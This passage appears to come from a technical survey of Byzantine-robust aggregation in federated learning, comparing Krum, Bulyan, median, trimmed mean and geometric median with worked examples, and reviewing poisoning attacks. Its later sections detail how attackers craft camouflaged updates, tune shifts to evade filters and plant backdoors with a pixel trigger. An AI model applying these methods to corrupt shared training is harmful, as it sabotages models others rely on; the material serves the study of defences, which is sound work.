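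In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) added Multi-Krum and Bulyan to the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They measured an overhead of 19% for Multi-Krum and 43% for Bulyan compared with ordinary TensorFlow when there was no attack. Their version of Bulyan computes the distances once and then just updates the scores after each selection, which avoids most of the repeated work. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) later combined the two rules into Multi-Bulyan and proved that its training speed approaches that of averaging when almost all clients are honest.

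### Measuring the worst case

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, compare Krum and Multi-Krum with a measure that does not depend on the length of the gradient. For any set of *n* updates *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and any group *S* of *n* − *f* of them that might be the honest ones, they compute

‖*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − x̄‖² / *V*

where x̄ is the mean of the updates in *S* and *V* is their average squared distance from that mean. The robustness coefficient κ* is the largest value this ratio can approach over all possible updates and all choices of *S*. It measures how far attackers can move the output from the honest mean, relative to how much honest clients disagree.

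In the seven-report example, *V* is 0.054. An output of 1.0 gives a ratio of 0.27, and an output of 1.49 gives 2.55. Plain averaging gives a ratio of 120 when both attackers send 10. Its κ* is infinite because the attackers can send arbitrarily large values. No rule can have a κ* below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is 0.67 here.

Their definition of Krum uses *n* − *f* − 1 neighbours, one more than the original's *n* − *f* − 2. On the seven reports it outputs 1.1. The extra neighbour also defeats the three attackers who sent 10 in the earlier example, because each attacker's score now includes its distance to an honest report. The bounds therefore require only an honest majority, *n* > 2*f*.

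For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove that κ* is at most (√2 + 1)²(*n* − *f*)/(*n* − 2*f*). This bound is about 3% below the best earlier one, which had 6 in place of (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83. For Multi-Krum, the same bound holds at small *m*, and a lower one applies above a threshold that is about 17% of *n* when attackers are rare. The bound is lowest at *m* = *n* − *f*, the largest value they consider. For 100 clients, their formulas give these ranges for κ*.

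| Attackers | Krum | Multi-Krum, *m* = *n* − *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 to 5.89 | 0.04 to 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
| 40 | 4.45 to 17.49 | 2.00 to 17.26 |

Multi-Krum's upper bound is never higher than Krum's and is much lower when attackers are few. With 40 attackers, the two are almost equal. The ranges the bounds give for κ* overlap for every *n* and *f*, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum has the smaller κ*. The evidence for Multi-Krum is still partly experimental, and Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which it beat Krum on both robustness and speed.

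They describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Damaskinos and colleagues had already claimed a proof of convergence for *m* up to *n* − *f* − 2, so it is better described as the first bound on Multi-Krum's κ*. This result is stricter because it limits the error for every possible set of updates and does not assume that honest clients draw from the same distribution.

The example behind Multi-Krum's lower bound uses no extreme reports. Suppose two of ten clients are attackers. Six honest clients report 0, two honest clients report −1, and the attackers report 0.99. Multi-Krum with *m* = 8 keeps the six zeros and the two attackers' reports, and drops the two reports of −1 because they are slightly farther from the zeros. The output is about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25.

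κ* does not register the weakness that El Mhamdi and colleagues found, because it also relies on Euclidean distance. In the network with 1,663,370 parameters, the attacker who added 10 to one coordinate moved the output by a squared distance of 100 when *V* was about 166. That is a ratio of 0.6, well within Krum's bounds, even though the attacker had overwhelmed the honest signal for that parameter. Preventing this requires a rule that examines each coordinate separately.

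## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

A server can also aggregate each parameter, or coordinate, separately. To compute the coordinate-wise median, it sorts the *n* values received for each coordinate and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if *n* is even. To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it drops a fraction β of the values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest.

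In the example with five honest reports (0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5) and two attackers at 10, the median is 1.2. Dropping two values from each end leaves 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.27. Both results are close to the honest mean of 1.12. Raising a report never lowers the output of either rule, so the attackers do the most damage when both send very high values or both send very low ones. They can move the median only between 1.0 and 1.2, and the trimmed mean between 0.97 and 1.27. With Krum, they could get an output of 1.49 by staying close to the honest reports.

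Adding 10 to a single coordinate, the attack that beat Krum, has very little effect on the median or trimmed mean. Suppose that ten of 100 clients are attackers and all send 10 for the same coordinate. The median is then higher than about 56% of the honest values. If the honest noise follows a normal distribution, that is 0.14 standard deviations above the honest average. A server that trims ten values from each end removes all the attackers' values but also the ten lowest honest ones, so its result is 0.21 standard deviations too high. Without attackers, the trimmed mean is the better of the two because its noise is about 3% greater than that of a plain average, while the median's is about 25% greater.

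### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the largest fraction of Byzantine clients it can tolerate without letting them push its output arbitrarily far. It is zero for the average, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, give it as one half for both coordinate-wise rules. With seven clients, attackers would need to control four to move the median above or below every honest value. The median can still be far from the honest mean. If three honest clients report 0 and two report 10, their mean is 4 and their median is 0, and two attackers who also send 10 move the median to 10. The trimmed mean reaches a breakdown point of one half only if the server trims almost half of the values from each end.

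The median protects a rating site in the same way. In Xie and Lui's example, where shills made up a fifth of the raters, the median would stay at 2, the score that honest buyers mostly gave. But on a five-star scale the median is very coarse, since a hotel that gets five stars from 55% of its guests has the same median as one that gets them from 95%.

### Error rates

Yin and colleagues worked out how close a server using either rule can bring a model to the best possible one. In their setting, each machine holds a fixed set of training examples and computes its gradient over them in every round. All the examples come from the same distribution. Their notation differs from the one used for Krum:

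- *n* is the number of examples on each machine,
- *m* is the number of machines, and
- α is the fraction of machines that are Byzantine.

They measure the error as the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with at least some minimum curvature everywhere), the error after enough rounds is at most of the order

trimmed mean: α/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*)

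median: α/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*) + 1/*n*

These expressions leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of parameters.

A gradient averaged over *n* examples has noise proportional to 1/√*n*. Byzantine machines can hide a bias within that noise, and the first term, α/√*n*, is the bias they can cause. The second term, 1/√(*nm*), is the ordinary sampling error of a model trained on *nm* examples, which remains even if every machine is honest. With 100 machines, 600 examples on each and ten attackers, both terms are 0.0041 if the noise of a single example is 1. More data on each honest machine reduces both terms, whereas adding machines reduces only the second if the attackers' share α stays the same.

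The median's extra term comes from skewness. If a distribution has a longer tail on one side, its median differs from its mean, and collecting more reports doesn't remove the difference. For example, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 has a median of 0.69. The average of ten draws is more symmetric and has a median of 0.97, and the average of 100 has a median of 0.997. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. With 600 examples per machine, 1/*n* is 0.0017, less than either of the other terms, but with ten examples it is 0.1, and the other terms are 0.032 each.

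Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have an error below the order of α/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*). The trimmed mean is therefore optimal, apart from the omitted factors, and so is the median if each machine has at least about as many examples as there are machines. Their analysis of the median shows that it keeps the benefit of averaging over machines, which Krum mostly loses. A simpler proof would have shown only that the median is as accurate as one honest machine, with an error of order 1/√*n*.

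The median's guarantee has an extra term but rests on weaker assumptions. The median requires gradients with bounded variance and skewness, while the trimmed mean requires sub-exponential gradients, for which very large values are exponentially rare. The trimmed mean also requires β to be at least α, and its first term is more precisely β/√*n*, so trimming more than necessary weakens the guarantee.

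The guarantee for the median has another condition, which is very restrictive for neural networks. It requires

α + √( *d* · log(…) / (*m*(1 − α)) ) + 0.47 *S*/√*n* < 1/2

where *d* is the number of parameters and *S* is the limit on skewness. For the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, the second term alone requires more than 6.6 million machines, even if the logarithm is only 1. The median may still work well with fewer, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

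Yin and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and trained a logistic regression model. Two machines replaced every label *y* with 9 − *y* and otherwise followed the protocol. With plain averaging, the attack reduced the model's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attack doesn't adapt to the aggregation rule, so the experiment mainly shows how vulnerable averaging is to two machines that send moderate values.

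They also tried to save communication by having each machine finish training on its own and send its model once. The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. For quadratic losses, they prove that this method has the same error rate as the median method that uses many rounds.

### Why the error grows with the number of parameters

In the network with 1,663,370 parameters and noise of 0.01 per coordinate, ten attackers among 100 clients can move the median by only 0.0014 in each coordinate. Over all coordinates, however, the output moves a distance of about 1.8, more than the noise of about 1.4 that remains after averaging 90 honest updates. The attackers can do this by sending a value only one standard deviation above the honest mean in every coordinate, and camouflaged attacks exploit this.

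The attackers are easy to detect if the server looks at all the coordinates together. Along the direction in which every parameter rises equally, honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the attackers' updates are 12.9 from the honest mean, or about 1,290 standard deviations. A rule that handles each coordinate separately never compares the updates along that direction.

Zhu and colleagues assume only that honest gradients have bounded covariance, meaning that their standard deviation is at most σ in any direction. The total noise across all *d* independent directions can still be as large as σ√*d*. Under this assumption, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can both have an error of at least order σ√(α*d*) when estimating a mean. The attackers' contribution to the best achievable error is only of order σ√α.

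An example with rare large values shows where the extra √*d* comes from. Suppose each coordinate of an honest update is independently 10 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. With many clients, the median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the server trims 5% from each end. Both rules therefore miss the mean by 0.1 in every coordinate. With 10,000 coordinates, the Euclidean error is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, although honest updates have a standard deviation of only about 1 in any direction. Keeping the rare values would be unsafe, because a small group of attackers could have sent them.

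Yin and colleagues' rates also grow with the dimension *d*, but only implicitly, through the variance of the whole update. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) states the dependence explicitly. The error term due to attackers is α√*d*/√*n* for the median and α*d*/√*n* for the trimmed mean, compared with α/√*n* in the lower bound. These are upper bounds, and the one for the trimmed mean may be loose, since under normally distributed noise the trimmed mean's shift also grows only with √*d*.

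The same paper describes how attackers can use the remaining error against a model whose loss is not bowl-shaped. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and the gradient is close to zero. A small bias can cancel the gradient nearby and create a false minimum, even if the server uses a robust rule. As a remedy, the paper proposes moving the parameters by a random amount several times and checking whether training then carries them far away.

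Filters from robust statistics can avoid the √*d* in the attackers' term by finding directions in which the updates vary too much and reducing the weight of the updates responsible. Zhu and colleagues adapt several of these filters to federated learning. Their basic filter takes on the order of α*m*²*d*³ steps per round, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for ten attackers among 100 clients and the network above. The median takes roughly *md* steps, or 166 million. Zhu and colleagues point out that faster versions of the filters could reduce the number of steps to about the same order as the median's.

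### The geometric median and iterative filtering

In one dimension, the median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. The geometric median applies this definition to whole vectors. It is the point *r* that minimises *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ, where *d*ᵢ is now the Euclidean distance from update *x*ᵢ to *r* and *n* is the number of clients.

Each distance *d*ᵢ falls fastest if *r* moves straight towards *x*ᵢ, and the vector (*x*ᵢ − *r*)/*d*ᵢ, which has length 1, points that way. At the minimum, these vectors cancel out:

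Σ (*x*ᵢ − *r*)/*d*ᵢ = 0

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe this as an equilibrium in which every participant pulls the result towards its own report with the same force. An attacker who moves ten times further away doesn't pull any harder. Rearranging the equation gives

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*d*ᵢ)

provided that *r* does not coincide with one of the reports. The geometric median is thus a weighted average in which each report's weight is the inverse of its distance from the result.

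The server cannot use the formula directly because the distances depend on *r*. Weiszfeld's algorithm starts with a guess such as the plain average, computes the distances, takes a new average with weights 1/*d*ᵢ, and repeats. On the seven reports, the estimate starts at 3.66, moves to 2.35, 1.68 and 1.44, and converges to the median of 1.2.

This is the same calculation as the iterative filtering of ratings by Laureti and colleagues with β = ½. (Their β is an exponent, unrelated to trimming.) If rater *i*'s scores for *M* items form the vector *x*ᵢ, their average squared distance from the consensus is *V*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ²/*M*. The weight 1/√*V*ᵢ is therefore √*M*/*d*ᵢ, and √*M* cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Both procedures also start from the plain average, so they agree at every step. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decoding Information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally-distorted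 sources*, start with β = ½ because it is numerically more stable, then shift towards β = 1 as the procedure continues.

The match requires every rater to score every item, so the method suits a federated server better than the sites it was designed for. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui's *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) uses the geometric median to combine clients' updates.

Results about the geometric median also apply to ratings. No minority of colluding raters can move the scores arbitrarily far, and there can be more than one solution only if all the reports lie on a line. This explains part of de Kerchove and Van Dooren's objection that the method of Laureti and colleagues may have several solutions. With β = 1, the weights are 1/*d*ᵢ², which corresponds to minimising the sum of the logarithms of the distances. That sum falls to minus infinity at every rater's own scores,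 so the procedure can settle on any of them. If three raters give every item a 4 and two give every item a 1, it can end at 4 or at 1, depending on where it starts. With β = ½, it approaches 4 from any starting score between 1 and 4.

The geometric median shares some of Krum's weakness to a large change in one coordinate, because it also measures the distance between whole updates. Suppose that ten of the 100 clients training the large digit network are attackers, who send the true gradient with 10 added to the same coordinate. Each attacker's update pulls the result along that coordinate with a force of 1. The 90 honest updates are about 12.9 away, almost entirely in other directions, so once the result has moved by *s*, each of them pulls it back with a force of only *s*/√(12.9² + *s*²). The forces balance when *s* is about 1.4, which is 140 times the noise in that coordinate and 1,000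 times the shift in the coordinate-wise median, but less than the shift of 10 that a single attacker could cause with Krum.

### Participants who want their own way

Some participants lie to pull the result toward their own view, not to spoil it. A guest who thinks a hotel deserves 3 stars, when nine others have given it an average of 4.5, may give it 1 star to bring the average closer to 3. An honest rating would bring the average to 4.35, while the exaggerated one brings it to 4.15. A hospital that wants a shared model to fit its own patients has a similar reason to exaggerate its updates.

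A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the outcome closer to their own preference by misreporting it. Moulin showed in 1980 that the median of single numbers is strategyproof. If someone's preference is below the median, reporting an even lower number doesn't change the median, and reporting a number above it can only move the median further from their preference. With an even number of participants, averaging the middle two reports is not strategyproof. If two people prefer 0 and 1, the result is 0.5, but the first can get exactly 0 by reporting −1. Adding a fictitious report to make the number of reports odd solves this problem.

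The geometric median is not strategyproof in two or more dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three participants in which one ends up as much as 15% further from their preferred outcome by reporting honestly than by telling the best lie. They also prove that the ratio of these two distances has no upper limit across all sets of reports. The worst cases arise when the other reports fall almost on a line, as in a polarised electorate that disagrees mainly about one issue. A participant then gains by reporting something closer to that line than their real preference. If everyone does this, the reports become even more polarised and the reward for lying grows.

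Large gains require a very particular preference, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues also examine the case of very many participants whose reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The gain from lying is then limited, and the limit depends on how much the combined pull of the others varies with direction. If moving the result slightly changes that pull equally in every direction, a participant gains nothing by lying. If the pull changes four times as fast in one direction as in another, the limit, by their formulas, is between 25% and 300%.

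The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for individuals, though not for groups that coordinate their reports. However, it can combine reports into something nobody would want. If three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing, while the geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

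These results apply to a single vote on a final outcome. In federated learning, a client reports a direction for the next step and votes again every round, so a client that plans ahead may still gain by misreporting, even if the rule is strategyproof within one round.

### Guessing the number of attackers

The median and the geometric median don't require the server to know *f*, but trimming does. In the seven-report example, a server that trims only one value from each end gets 2.96, because one of the two attackers' values remains. Trimming two gives 1.27, and trimming three leaves only the median of 1.2.

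Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse what happens when the estimated number of attackers, *f̂*, differs from the true number, *f*. If *f̂* is below *f*, a rule that can withstand *f̂* attackers may have unbounded error. They give the trimmed mean as an example, since attackers who outnumber the trimmed values can send arbitrarily large values. They also prove that training can then diverge, even on a loss that would otherwise be easy to minimise.

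If the guess is too high, the server ignores honest clients. To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues use the same kind of ratio as Bareilles and colleagues, the squared error of the output divided by the variance of the honest updates. They show that the worst-case ratio is at least

*f̂* / (*n* − *f* − *f̂*)

for any rule that withstands *f̂* attackers.

To see why, suppose that all ten clients are honest, three report 1 and seven report 0, and the server has guessed *f̂* = 3. The server cannot rule out that the three are attackers, in which case the honest clients would all agree on 0 and the only acceptable output would be 0. The rule must therefore output 0, although the true mean is 0.3. The squared error is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so the ratio is 3/7, which matches the formula for *n* = 10 and *f* = 0.

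With 100 clients and ten attackers, the lower bound rises from 0.125 for a correct guess of the number of attackers to 0.29 for a guess of 20 and 0.8 for a guess of 40. Chen and colleagues construct a rule whose ratio is at most 84 times the bound, so the bound has the right order of growth, but the constant is very large. In training, the remaining error is also proportional to how much the clients' data differ, so guessing too high adds little error if the clients have similar data.

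They tested this by using the trimmed mean to train an image classifier across 16 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attackers sent random numbers. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for clients with very different data and for clients with similar data.

| Values trimmed from each end | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
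|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers and similar data, trimming one value too few reduces accuracy by 50 points, while trimming three too many reduces it by less than 2. With very different data, trimming three too many reduces accuracy by about 11 points. Sending random numbers is a crude attack, and attackers who adapted to the rule could do more damage even with a correct guess.

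Trimming seven of 16 values from each end leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. The median therefore trims as much as possible, so the server doesn't have to guess *f*. In this experiment, the median was 22 points less accurate than plain averaging when all the clients were honest but had very different data.

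## Attacks that hide within honest variation

The attackers in Chen and colleagues' experiment sent random numbers, which usually lie far from every honest update. Attackers who know how filters work can instead use a camouflaged attack, in which every false report stays within the spread of the honest reports, so no single one looks abnormal.

In the seven-report example, the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.12. Suppose the two attackers send 0.9 instead of 10.

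| Rule | Output if both send 10 | Output if both send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.66 | 1.06 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, two values from each end | 1.27 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, *m* = 5 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Averaging is the best rule against the camouflaged attack, although it is the worst against the crude one. Under the camouflaged attack, the trimmed mean discards three honest reports and only one dishonest one. Krum selects an attacker because the two attackers submit identical reports. Each therefore has one neighbour at distance zero and two more at a distance of 0.1, for a score of 0.02, which is lower than the best honest score of 0.03.

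Camouflage lets the attackers do harm without knowing which rule the server uses. A report of 0.9 does some harm under every rule in the table, while a report of −100 would do nothing against Krum. Against the median, camouflage gains them nothing, since sending −100 would also have moved it to 1.0.

### Choosing the size of the shift

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg turn this idea into a procedure for whole models. In each round, the attackers

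1. compute honest updates from the data on their own *f* clients,
2. use these to estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each parameter,
3. choose a number *z*, and
4. all send μ + *z*σ for every parameter.

The attackers never see the honest clients' updates, so they need much less knowledge than the Byzantine model assumes they have. But their estimates are rough, and with 12 clients the estimated mean of a parameter is typically off by about 0.29σ. A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* pointed out that the paper did not specify whether the attackers in its experiments used only their own clients' data. If they used other data, the claim that they need only their own would have no support.

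The procedure chooses *z* so that the attackers' value is likely to be the median. If 24 of 50 clients are attackers, they need two honest clients further out than themselves to complete a majority of 26. The preprint looks for the value that 48/50, or 96%, of a normal distribution lies below, which gives *z* = 1.75. In general, with *s* as the number of honest clients needed, *z* is the largest number for which

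Φ(*z*) < (*n* − *s*)/*n*, where *s* = ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋ − *f*

and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

This formula overstates how far the attackers can go, because the *s* clients must come from the *n* − *f* honest ones, not from all *n*. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses (*n* − *f* − *s*)/(*n* − *f*) and credits it to Baruch and colleagues. A reviewer of the original submission suggested the same correction. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, the corrected formula gives 24/26 and lowers *z* from 1.75 to 1.43. For each parameter, the chance that at least two of the 26 honest values lie further out is about 60% at 1.43, but only about 28% at 1.75.

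If no honest value lies above the attackers' values, the median falls between the two highest honest values, which is nearly as bad for the server as a median the attackers chose themselves.

### Why the filters did worse than averaging

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much a small shift can harm the model when every client is shifted. They moved every parameter by the same number of standard deviations and averaged the results. The table gives the models' best accuracy, in per cent, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs).

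| Shift | 0 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

Classifying the digits is easy, so the clients' gradients soon point in similar directions, and the small σ limits how far attackers can shift their gradients while staying within the honest variation. The gradients vary more on the photographs, where a shift of half a standard deviation is enough to halve the accuracy.

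In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, about 20% of 51 clients were attackers and *z* was 1. The drops in accuracy below are relative to the original 59.6%. The last column is a rough estimate of how far ten attackers can move a typical parameter under each rule, assuming that honest values are normally distributed and independent across parameters.

| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
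| Average | 28% | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 0.5σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 0.8σ |
| Krum | 66% | 1σ |

Averaging dilutes the attack, because ten shifted reports among 51 move the mean by 10/51 of a standard deviation. The trimmed mean in this experiment averages the *n* − 2*f* values nearest to the median, here 31. All ten attackers' reports are just close enough to the median to be included, but 20 of the 41 honest reports are not, so the attackers' share of the average rises from a fifth to a third.

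Bulyan increases the attackers' share further. Its first stage keeps 31 updates, including nearly all the attackers', and its second stage averages the 11 values nearest to the median. By the same estimate, more than half of those 11 come from attackers.

Krum outputs one attacker's update, so no other updates dilute it. In the earlier example of the large digit network, the squared distance between two honest updates was about 333. An update shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate is equally far from an honest one, because the shift contributes 166 and the honest client's noise another 166. Krum selects an attacker because the attackers' updates are identical. With ten attackers among 51 clients, each attacker has nine neighbours at a squared distance of zero and 30 at 333, for a score of about 10,000, while an honest update has a higher score of about 13,000. The experiment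 is consistent with this explanation, since accuracy fell by 66% to about 20%, almost exactly what the model reached when every client was an attacker.

An attack on Krum also requires only one attacker to submit the false update, and accuracy under Krum fell by a third when only 5% of the clients were attackers. With 10%, all three filters lost a great deal of accuracy.

On MNIST, with 12 attackers and a shift of 1.5σ, averaging again did best, followed by the trimmed mean, Bulyan and Krum. These results contradict the estimate, which predicts that Krum would reject any shift above about 1.36σ and that the trimmed mean would discard the attackers' values. Real updates must therefore be less regular than the estimate assumes.

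Averaging is still unsafe. Baruch and colleagues note that the attackers could have one client send huge values in case the server averages, while the others carry out the camouflaged attack in case it filters.

### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. It leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so the server has less reason to suspect an attack. Baruch and colleagues plant one by starting from the estimated mean μ and training that model on examples with the trigger and the false label. The loss they use is

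α · (loss on the backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · (distance from μ)

The distance measures each parameter's change in units of *z*σ, so changes within the permitted range add little to it, but its growth is steep beyond that range. Finally, the attackers clip any parameter that still lies outside μ ± *z*σ to that range, and all send the result.

In one test, 12 of 51 clients were attackers, the trigger was a bright square of 5 × 5 pixels in the upper left corner, and the false label was class 0. Both α and *z* were 0.2. The table shows the percentage of ordinary images classified correctly and the percentage of images with the square that received the false label.

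| Rule | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST backdoor | CIFAR-10 backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |

A server that saw 95% instead of 96% on MNIST would have little reason to worry. The loss on CIFAR-10 is larger, but a server training a new model doesn't know what accuracy to expect. Averaging resisted this version of the attack well. But when Baruch and colleagues raised *z* to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked every time under averaging too, and ordinary accuracy was 95.6%.

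They also planted backdoors for single images. The model gave the chosen image the false label in more than 95% of rounds, and MNIST accuracy fell by less than one point under every rule.

### How undetectable the attack is

The attack on accuracy used much larger shifts than the formula for *z* allows. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, the attack needs 14 honest clients to lie farther from the mean than the attackers do. The preprint's formula then gives a *z* of 0.60 and the corrected one gives 0.36, but the MNIST experiment used 1.5. Baruch and colleagues justify this by saying that *z* can be 1.75 with 50 clients and that 1.5 leaves room for errors in the estimates. However, the value of 1.75 is for 24 attackers, twice as many as in the experiment.

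The attackers in these experiments were therefore not at the median, where the theory places them. They still did harm because a filter that averages the values around the median also keeps some that lie well to one side of it. The estimate above suggests that 1σ is close to the largest shift at which the trimmed mean keeps all ten attackers in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the formula is a poor guide to how much damage the attackers can do. The backdoor experiments are better evidence for the theory, since their *z* of 0.2 is within both limits.

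The abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough* describes an attack that "operates within the population variance" and that existing defences do not detect. The paper shows this for the defences it tested, but a reviewer objected to its broader claim that the attack would go unnoticed whichever defence the server chose. A server could find the attackers by looking for identical updates, which honest clients almost never send, though the attackers could avoid this by adding a little noise.

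Noise would not hide the malicious updates' common direction, though. The attack is hard to detect one coordinate at a time or from distances alone, but the filters that Zhu and colleagues adapted are designed to find such directions.

Another reviewer asked whether the main message was a tautology, because defences naturally fail when their assumptions do not hold. The conference's final assessment of *A Little Is Enough* also said that some of the defences might still be robust in their original setting. This is true of Krum, whose guarantee requires the gradient to be much larger than the noise. But that guarantee does not protect a server if ordinary training on MNIST already violates the assumption.

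The attack depends on differences between honest clients' gradients. If each client averages its gradient over four times as many examples, σ halves, and so does the shift that the attackers can hide. The DRACO defence removes these differences by having the server give the same data to several machines and accept the answer that most of them return. With up to 12 attackers, it needs 25 machines to compute each gradient, which takes a lot of computation in a data centre. In federated learning, it would also require clients to share data they are supposed to keep private.

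Later researchers have mostly treated *z* as a setting to tune. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the calculated value did little harm in a federation of a few organisations, so its simulated attackers use a *z* slightly above 1. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the trimmed mean and Krum lost much of their accuracy on MNIST when 30% of clients attacked with *z* = 1.5.

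The attack also works outside image classification. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) tests it on models that output a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attack damaged several robust rules, Krum and Multi-Krum most of all. The paper's own method, in which clients share only a fifth of the model's coordinates each round, resisted the attack well, but the paper does not claim that it would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

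### Turning the step around

The shift in *A Little Is Enough* has the same sign for every parameter, whichever way training is moving. Attackers can do more harm by opposing the gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that guarantees based on distance overlook this. An aggregate can be close to the true gradient *g* and still point the wrong way if *g* is short. They therefore require that

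⟨*g*, E*F*⟩ ≥ 0

where E*F* is the rule's average output. Attackers who make this scalar product negative cause the server, on average, to step uphill.

The median fails this test if almost half of the clients are attackers. Suppose three honest clients report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers report −4 and −2. The median is −0.1. When there is one fewer attacker than honest clients and all the attackers report very low values, the median is always the lowest honest report. Xie and colleagues prove that its expected value has the wrong sign if the gradient in that coordinate is smaller in magnitude than σ/√(*n* − *f* − 1), which is 0.29σ for 13 honest clients and 12 attackers. If the honest reports are normally distributed, the limit rises to 1.67σ, because the lowest of 13 reports is on average that far below the mean.

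Krum fails when the attackers send small values. In another example, six honest clients report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three attackers report −0.1. Each attacker's report scores 0.0244, and the best honest report scores 0.0304. Krum picks the report with the lowest score, so it outputs −0.1.

They tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Every attacker sent −ε times the average honest gradient. With 12 attackers, training under the median failed for an ε of 0.1 or 10 and made no progress when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers, training under Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but succeeded at 10, where the false reports were too far from the honest ones for Krum to select. These are the most attackers each rule is supposed to tolerate, so the results are little evidence of what a few attackers could do.

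According to Xie and colleagues, earlier tests missed the problem because of the attacks they used. Blanchard and colleagues' attackers sent the opposite of the gradient scaled up to a great length, which Krum handles well. Yin and colleagues' attackers swapped labels, which probably scatters false values on both sides of the honest ones, so that the false values partly cancel out.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turn the choice of false reports into an optimisation problem. Let **s** be a list with +1 for every parameter that would rise in this round without an attack and −1 for every parameter that would fall. If **w** is the model the server would have computed and **w**′ the model it computes under attack, the attackers maximise

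**s** · (**w** − **w**′)

Against Krum, the attackers start from the current global model, move every parameter by λ against its expected direction of change, and place all their reports at or very near that point. They then simulate Krum, halving λ until Krum selects one of their reports. Against the median and the trimmed mean, they report values just above the highest honest value or just below the lowest, whichever opposes the expected change. If they see only their own clients' data, they estimate the directions from it and report values three to four standard deviations from the mean. Most of these values lie outside the honest range, so this version relies more on the rules' remaining bias than on resembling honest reports.

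Fang and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 clients whose data differed considerably, with 20 of the clients compromised. A neural network trained on MNIST had the following error rates, in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Swapped labels | Attackers see only their own clients | Attackers see everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

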